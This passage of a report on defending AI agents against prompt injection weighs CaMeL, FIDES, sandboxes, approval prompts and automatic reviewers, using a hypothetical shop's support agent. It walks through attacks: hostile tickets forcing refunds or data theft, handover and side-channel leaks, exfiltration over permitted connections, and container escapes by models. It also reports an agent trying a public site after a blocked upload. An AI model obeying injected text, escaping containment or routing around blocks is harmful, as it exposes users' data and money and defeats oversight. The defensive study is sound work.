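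Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", but an agent with only two can still do harm. Suppose the shop removes the agent's access to orders and payments, leaving only tickets and email. An attacker could still send a ticket containing strangers' email addresses and have the agent send each one a fake payment link. The attacker needs no private data, and the emails would come from the shop's real address.

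The properties can also be hard to count. Cline's issue agent read strangers' text, could run commands, and had a route to the publishing credentials through the shared build cache. A reviewer could easily have counted only the first two, because the agent seemed to have no access to anything sensitive.

The rule covers only one session at a time, which leaves another gap. If the support agent saves notes from a hostile ticket, a later session may read them while it has access to orders and refunds. That session has all three properties even though it never opens a ticket, so the shop has to treat the notes as untrustworthy too.

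### Four controls in ordinary code

Under both rules, designers avoid certain combinations of properties, but many useful agents need all three. If the shop's agent does, the shop can limit each tool in code that the model can't change.

The payment service can check every refund itself. It looks up which customer opened the ticket, confirms that the order is theirs and hasn't already been refunded, and returns the money only to the card used for the purchase. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar check for a furniture shop's chatbot, to prevent one customer from returning another's order. This check limits what an attacker can do through the agent. Giving the agent its own login doesn't, because a valid credential may let the agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take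 there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). The check also has to cover every route to the action, which AutoGen Studio's login check didn't.

Allowlists for tool parameters reduce the number of bugs an attacker can reach. If the search tool accepts only an eight-digit order number, SQL text never reaches the faulty query, even if nobody has fixed it. Microsoft's fix for the hotel search flaw relied on the same principle. Allowlists work less well for free text, such as the body of an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could hide sensitive data in an email as invisible characters. The shop can avoid this in most replies by having the agent choose from fixed templates.

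Short-lived credentials limited to one task restrict what an attacker can do and for how long. When a ticket arrives, the shop's software could issue a token that permits one refund on one order and expires after ten minutes. The npm token that Cline's intruder used had neither limit. A short lifetime doesn't help if the hijacked agent acts at once. Ordinary code also has to choose which order the token covers, because a hijacked agent that can request a token for any order will request one for the order the attacker wants.

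A limit on outgoing network access restricts the agent's machine to a list of approved addresses. For the support agent, these might be the order database, the payment service and the mail service. A firewall can enforce this list on every connection, whereas the list in TicketOracle's prompt sometimes failed. The limit leaves a hijacked agent with fewer routes for sending out stolen data and fewer other systems to attack. It does not prevent misuse of an approved service, as in EchoLeak, so the support agent can still put stolen data in an email.

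These controls don't have to detect attacks, but a value can pass all of them and still be wrong. For example, the shop might allow the agent to send order details to any of its 50 suppliers. A malicious ticket could then make the agent send them to the wrong one. To catch this, the software has to track whether the choice of supplier came from a ticket.

### A ticket's path through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks where each value came from. It builds on Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, for example as "summary 1", without seeing what they contain.

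In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the DeepMind researchers with finding a gap in this division. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. An instruction hidden in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, so the unchanged plan sends the document to the attacker.

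CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and checks the values. CaMeL assumes that the request comes from someone trustworthy, so for the support agent it has to come from the shop, such as "Handle ticket 4127 under our returns policy."

1. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the ticket, extracts an order number and a reason, finds the order, refunds its price if the reason is damage, and emails a confirmation.
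2. The interpreter starts the program, fetches the ticket and labels its text as a stranger's.
3. The interpreter gives the ticket to the reader, which has to answer with a number and one of four listed reasons. The ticket contains instructions to refund $500 and email out the customer list. Even if the reader follows them, it has no tools, and its answer has no place for either instruction.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records its origin. Anything the program calculates from the answer inherits the label.
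5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small function written in advance. The refund policy might require that the order belong to the customer who opened the ticket. If the reader returned someone else's order number, the interpreter blocks the refund.

CaMeL's labels, which it calls capabilities, record a value's source and who may read it, unlike Hardy's capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the reader can't send instructions to the planner and can only change a variable's value.

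The attacker can still claim that an undamaged lamp arrived broken and get $38, as they could with a human clerk. CaMeL also doesn't fix the SQL flaw in the search tool. If the reader may return any text as the order number and no policy checks it, the attacker can still exploit the flaw, because searching for the order is a legitimate part of the plan.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

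Willison quotes the DeepMind paper's claim that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support this claim more for security than for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That figure may be too pessimistic, because *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL and presents a rival system, which completed 59 tasks.

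*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without the protection. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL paper. They divided the tools in each AgentDojo workplace among several agents. A coordinating agent passes parts of the user's request to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. The table shows the attack success rate over 949 tests for each model and setup. Multi-CaMeL is the researchers' extension of CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

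| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to the two most vulnerable models. The test can't measure any benefit for GPT-5.5, because no attack on that model worked even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. The case for using CaMeL with such a model therefore depends more on how CaMeL works than on these scores.

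The researchers measured the effect on task completion using a second benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. More capable models seem to be better at writing plans that work under these restrictions.

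A company would probably lose more than this, because Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies on where data could go. Their version fixed the sequence of actions but would have let the document go to the false Bob. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

CaMeL also takes effort to set up. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and developers have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process that output before seeing any of it. For agents that operate a whole computer, the planner's programs become long because they have to cover many things that might appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives averages of 213 lines and 41 tool calls for its main version, compared with 52 lines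 and five calls for AgentDojo tasks. All of these figures come from laboratory tests, so they don't show how much a live support agent would lose.

### How attackers could get around it

The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the multi-agent tests all exploited handovers between agents. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read this text, but its program pasted the summary into a message to a third agent, whose job was to send notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added an email to the outside address.

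Each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but the untrusted text became trusted because an agent treats whoever calls it as its user. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting the message into an instruction, which the next planner reads, and a set of values, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The same applies to the support agent if it passes tickets to a separate refund agent.

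*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three other gaps that remain even with a single agent: CaMeL trusts the initial request, an attacker can manipulate the output, and information can leak through side channels. If a user pastes text from a malicious website into a request, the planner will treat it as the user's own words. A hostile document can also make the model that reads it write a false summary, which may persuade a person to do what the agent can't.

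Garby and colleagues found two ways secrets can leak despite the interpreter's tracking. In the first, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance isn't low, the program skips that step, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. A later step can then email it to anyone. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

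These leaks are probably hard to exploit through a ticket, because the planner writes the program without reading the ticket. They matter more if the attacker is the one making the request, or if the planner writes a program that leaks by chance. They also show that CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter having no bugs. Garby and colleagues developed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved its tracking rules correct with a proof-checking program. Their test agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs in AgentDojo's bank, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does when run without its policy checks.

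### Simpler patterns

Many agents don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six designs that follow one principle: after an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table shows how they apply to the shop.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile ticket can still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
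| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list | Requests that aren't on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email | Extra steps in response to what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about that ticket | Work that requires reading several documents together |
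| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text by name while another model reads it | Change a value, such as an address | Plans that depend on the wording of the text |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy catches it | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the customer's words after turning them into a request | Influence that first conversion | Replies that respond to the customer's own words |

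For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimization patterns. In the shop, the model could turn a ticket into one of perhaps 20 requests, such as "refund a damaged item", and a separate step could write the reply without seeing the ticket. This design requires fewer resources than CaMeL and is easier to check. The payment service must still run its own checks, because the action selector doesn't prevent a refund on somebody else's order. The researchers recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough.

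### Labels instead of a fixed plan

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the technique without making the planner write the whole program in advance.

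FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When it combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. For example, a summary of a trusted and an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann and Ben may read the first email, and Ben and Cara the second, only Ben may read the summary.

FIDES hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and policies can then block actions such as payments. Instead of opening a variable, the planner can have an isolated model answer a restricted question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to contain new instructions, so a policy can let the planner act on it. A malicious email might still cause an unwanted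 meeting, but it couldn't make the planner do something else entirely.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows how many injections succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The injection counts exclude cases that AgentDojo had misjudged.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
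|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack, with or without FIDES's variables. The variables usually let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had blocked, except in travel, where the policies had blocked little and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. A stronger model, o1, handled them much better. With policies turned off, FIDES with o1 did only 6.3% worse than an ordinary o1 agent. Each question to the isolated model adds a step, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run, and the researchers had not tried to reduce either problem.

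The zero result also depends on what the policies forbade. After the agent had read untrusted text, they still allowed some actions, such as sending Slack messages without web links, so an attacker could still affect what those messages said.

### Does strict separation defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use agents because they can respond to things nobody planned for. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and cut a child's hand, an ordinary agent might alert a manager. A CaMeL program that extracts only an order number and a reason would send a refund and a confirmation. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In several, an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

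Many of FIDES's failures in banking were harder to avoid because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policies are meant to prevent. No rule can allow every useful instruction in a document and block every harmful one without some way to judge the instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns limit agents. They argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models, so developers should build agents for specific applications. This seems right for the shop. Most of its tickets are probably requests for one of a few things, and the program can pass anything else, including a report of an injury, to an employee. Staff will spend more time on tickets than they would with a more flexible agent.

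Separating the planner from the reader limits an application more when its next step often depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found that the agent had to see untrusted text before choosing its actions in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Garby and colleagues also object to building this separation into every agent. In LLMbda, developers can isolate untrusted text only where a task needs it, and the labels still apply everywhere else.

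The reply is weakest for coding agents, which have to read unfamiliar code and documentation and act on what they learn. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose would show the agent only a formal list of a library's functions, without explanations or examples, and perhaps with names limited to 30 characters. Few programmers would accept that restriction, yet a hijacked coding agent can do more damage than almost any other kind. Developers can still limit its credentials and outgoing connections, but they have to depend more on isolating the machine where it works.

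## Do sandboxes and approval prompts contain a hijacked agent?

Companies contain coding agents mainly with sandboxes and approval prompts. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach, and an approval prompt makes the agent wait until a person allows its next action. Both can limit the damage from a hijacked agent. But the agent can still misuse connections that the sandbox permits, and people approve nearly every prompt.

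### What each kind of isolation separates

The table compares the main kinds of isolation, with examples from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and what each program is allowed to do.

| Type | What it separates | What the code inside still shares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Chosen programs, through rules on which files and connections they may use | The computer's operating system, and any files the rules allow | Claude Code's shell commands, which can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default |
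| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The host computer's kernel | Code that Claude runs for users of claude.ai, in a container with extra protection called gVisor |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The physical hardware, and any folders the user connects | Code that Claude runs in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work |

Code in an ordinary container uses the host's kernel directly, so it can escape through a flaw in that kernel. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the code and the host's kernel. To escape a virtual machine, code usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that keeps the machine apart from its host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that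 a container alone is generally not a strong boundary. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it.

A strong sandbox helps less if part of the agent runs outside it. According to *sandbox environments* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. File tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the user's computer, so the hook that Mini Shai-Hulud adds would run outside this sandbox. Developers can avoid this gap by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

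Developers tend to move parts of an agent out of its sandbox for convenience. Cowork at first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, users couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the controlling program out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the MCP servers that users install on their own computers, partly because some needed to reach a database there. Anthropic says that moving the controlling program had little effect on security. Moving the MCP servers may matter more, because an attacker who exploits a bug in one of them is now on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine.

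### What no sandbox controls

Suppose the online shop puts its support agent in a virtual machine with no flaws. The agent still needs a connection to the payment service to do its job. A hostile ticket makes it request a $500 refund for a $38 lamp, the request leaves through the approved connection, and the payment service sends the money, all without anything escaping from the virtual machine. The virtual machine also doesn't make the SQL flaw in the order search any harder to reach, because the search runs on another server that the agent is supposed to use.

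The virtual machine does prevent other kinds of damage. If the ticket made the agent run a program, that program couldn't read the host's files or attack systems outside the approved list. To stop the refund, the shop needs a check in the payment service.

Stolen data can also leave through a permitted connection. Someone outside Anthropic reported such a flaw in Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Cowork can't work without access to that service. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data still got out. It now thinks of approving an address as allowing everything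 that anyone can do there.

An agent can also read credentials stored inside its sandbox. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a prompt and asking them to run it. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude Code to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this isn't a general success rate. A filter for injected text may not stop such an attack, because the instruction comes from the user. Cowork keeps its users' credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token that Anthropic can cancel separately.

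### The file helper in Semantic Kernel

In CVE-2026-25592, the Semantic Kernel flaw mentioned earlier, the sandbox's isolation had no bug. The framework has a plugin that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own files and can't access the host, the computer where the agent runs. Helper functions on the host copy files between the two.

Only the application's own code was supposed to call these helpers, but in the version for Microsoft's .NET platform, somebody had mistakenly labelled the download helper as a tool. Semantic Kernel therefore let the model call it and choose where on the host to save the file, and the helper accepted any location.

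An attacker who could inject a prompt could have the agent create a malicious program in the sandbox and save it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time a user signed in. The upload helper had a similar flaw in both the .NET and Python versions, which could let an attacker copy passwords and keys from the host into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the label from the download helper, so the model can no longer call it. That change alone breaks the attack. The helper now also checks that the location is in a permitted folder, in case a developer's own code passes it a bad one. The flaw affects .NET versions before 1.71.0.

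A tester who examined only the cloud sandbox would have found nothing wrong. Finding this flaw requires a list of every function the model can call and the machine each one runs on.

Sandbox software can have bugs too. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, cites two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725. Anthropic describes three more flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let a project run code before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it acts on the project's settings. In Anthropic's experience, widely used hypervisors and container software have held up, and the failures were in software it had built around them.

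### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. These rates don't prove that people click without reading, although they are often taken as proof. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

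The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so developers at work may do better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout a session. Fatigue or habit probably explains it, unless the testers who saw the most prompts were less careful to begin with.

People without software experience did somewhat better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Each participant saw plain descriptions of the actions and used one of three systems.

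- Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven.
- In the second group, a model allowed some actions itself and asked about the rest. It asked about all seven, and the participants approved 46%.
- The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system then asked about one of the seven, they approved it 67% of the time.

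Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. The 67% also partly reflects who saw the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But the third group still blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions overall, compared with 60% in the first group. This comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one because Yan didn't assign everyone in the third group at random.

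The second group's result is the most worrying for the shop. The group's model flagged every action that went too far, but people let almost half through. If the shop's software sends suspicious refunds to a busy employee for approval, many may be paid anyway.

Prompts can also leave out information that people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt told them too little, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. A request that looks harmless by itself can also complete a harmful series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

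Constant prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that nearly half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns vendors that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. A product that learns from such approvals to ask less often could be reducing its prompts because users have stopped reading them.

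People might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. The comparison is imperfect because a plan may be wrong in more ways than a command. Still, the shop would probably do better to ask an employee about five unusual refunds a day than about all 200.

### What happened when vendors replaced the prompts

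Claude Code's process sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer has to ask about most actions that stay inside it. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions got through before or after the sandbox was added.

Vendors increasingly use a second model to review actions that cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and without the reviewer a person would have had to answer prompts about the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to wait for the user after the other three.

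Anthropic's reviewer, auto mode, became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. An injected instruction therefore can't address the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

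The reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, then reconsiders only those it would block. In Anthropic's tests, this second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The table shows the share of dangerous or unauthorized actions that each reviewer missed in different tests.

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Missed | Source |
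|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Actions that went too far on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
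| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases in which the agent went too far | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections that ran code or sent out data | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't. They say their workload differs from Anthropic's and their result doesn't contradict its figure. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often used these edits to achieve the same effect. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

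Ji and colleagues tested an early version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since changed, but their result is still a useful warning about vague instructions. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own cases, where the reviewer usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The support agent's standing instruction to "handle tickets" is similarly vague. A reviewer like auto mode also wouldn't see the ticket or the order, so it couldn't detect that $500 is too much for that lamp.

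For prompt injection, Anthropic relies on the commissioned test described earlier, in which every attack on Claude in auto mode failed. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without the reviewer, so the test reveals little about what the reviewer added. Its effect is clearer in the Codex results, where Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by roughly two thirds, from 19% with full access to 5.8%. In a 2026 test, the AI Now Institute got Claude Code and Codex to run its code despite automatic review.

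On this evidence, an automatic reviewer is better than a tired person clicking through prompts, at least for commands that are plainly dangerous. It may be worse than a person who checks every action carefully. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, prefers auto mode to constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He notes that the reviewer would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

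Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that their reviewer offers no guarantee and that people have misled it in tests. Actions the agent takes inside the sandbox also never reach the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that using it changes the reviewer but grants no new permissions. The sandbox therefore still limits what a hijacked agent can do without asking for approval.

### Testing a sandbox against an agent that can find flaws

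As the Hugging Face incident showed, controls designed to hold ordinary programs may not hold an agent that looks for their weaknesses.

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well models can escape from containers. They built 18 containers, each with a known flaw or a configuration mistake, and told the models to get out and read a file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still contained. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on common configuration mistakes but never solved the hardest tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

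A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview escaped from every container at least once in five tries. Some of this improvement may come from letting the newer models process up to 40 times as much text per attempt. Mythos failed 14 times, a success rate of about 84% per attempt if it had five tries at each task. In all 14 cases, its sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to escape.

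Since the researchers planted the flaws, these rates don't measure how often a model could escape from a patched and properly configured container. The test also left out unknown flaws and attacks on hypervisors, and nobody was monitoring the models. But during development the models found four ways out that professional sandbox builders had left by accident, including a default login to the surrounding virtual machine.

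*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts six papers that test agents or their sandboxes in ways like this. A more decisive test would use the exact setup companies run, with all patches installed, no planted flaws and every tool the agent normally has. The tools matter because mistakes like Semantic Kernel's occur there. Independent testers would give the strongest available models as much time and computing power as a serious attacker could devote.

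One escape would prove the sandbox unsafe until somebody fixed it. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because the testers may have missed an escape that works only rarely, and a better model might succeed next year. Repeated failures by several generations of models would be good evidence that the sandbox is strong, but they could not prove that it has no flaws.

### Giving useful access without creating a way out

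Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork with a small program inside the virtual machine that checks each request to Anthropic's service. The program allows only requests that carry the machine's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to be inside the machine because, to the server, a request with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's.

This works for one service whose requests Anthropic understands completely. An agent connected to email, a code repository and a customer database needs a different check for each. For the shop's email tool, code can check the recipient, but it can't easily tell whether the text contains another customer's address.

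An agent may also look for a way around an obstacle when it hasn't been hijacked. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, so blocking one route may just lead them to try the next. This persistence is often helpful in a legitimate task, but it would help the attacker if the agent were pursuing an injected goal.

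It is unclear how much useful access an agent can have before containment fails. Researchers could test this by putting marked secrets in the agent's sandbox, connecting the agent to the services it normally uses, and having skilled attackers try to get the secrets out through those services. They would also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. If almost no secrets got out and the agent still did almost all of its work, access and containment would be compatible for that set of services. If every setup that kept the secrets in also made the agent much less useful, companies would have to choose between access and containment, as they often do with CaMeL.

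### Stopping fast actions in time

Monitoring can limit the damage after the other controls fail, but isolating an agent makes it harder to monitor. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs. This software can detect Cowork's virtual machine but not the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export records of that activity, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

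Logs may not help much either. Anthropic notes that after a hijacked agent has sent data out through a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this slows the agent down.

Human supervisors are also checking agents' actions less often. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so a hijacked agent can finish a harmful action before anyone checks.

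An automatic reviewer works fast enough because it decides before each action. Auto mode also goes back to asking the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limits how often a hijacked agent can try, but three tries may be enough. If each had an independent 11% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that blocks one version of an action will often block similar ones.

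How fast monitoring has to be depends on the harm. An alarm can stop most of a long series of small refunds, but it comes too late for a single query that exposes every customer's address. The alarm also has to turn off the tool automatically, or the delay can be as long as it was at Cline.

The published tests mostly count how many bad actions a reviewer recognises, and don't measure how much harm happens before someone or something stops the agent. A company could measure this by running harmless simulated attacks on its live systems at an agent's full speed, without warning the people on duty. It would record how long each alarm took, how long it took to cut off the agent, and what the agent had done by then. If the system reliably cut off slow attacks but not single damaging actions, the company would know which actions need checking before they run.

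## Why does a patch not end the problem, and who is responsible for it?

After an alarm has cut off a hijacked agent, the company still has to repair it. Installing a fixed version is often most of the job for ordinary software, but after an agent is patched, its model may still follow some injected instructions, other products may still contain copies of the faulty code, stolen credentials may still work, and hostile text may remain in the agent's memory.

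### What stays behind

After Microsoft fixed the hotel search flaw in Semantic Kernel, the search no longer runs Python that the model outputs as a "city". But the fix did not change the model, so an attacker may still get it to output such text, and can try similar text on the agent's other tools.

Some fixes may not close the sink. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers got an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to leak data without any user clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. The researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that filtered out their injected text, so different wording might still work.

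Microsoft has patched its Copilot assistants several times, and each patch closed a route for stealing data without making the model immune to the next injection. The flaws include EchoLeak, from 2025, and Reprompt, which the security company Varonis described in early 2026 and which could steal data from Copilot after a single click. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw found by Varonis, which leaked data through a specially written link and could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

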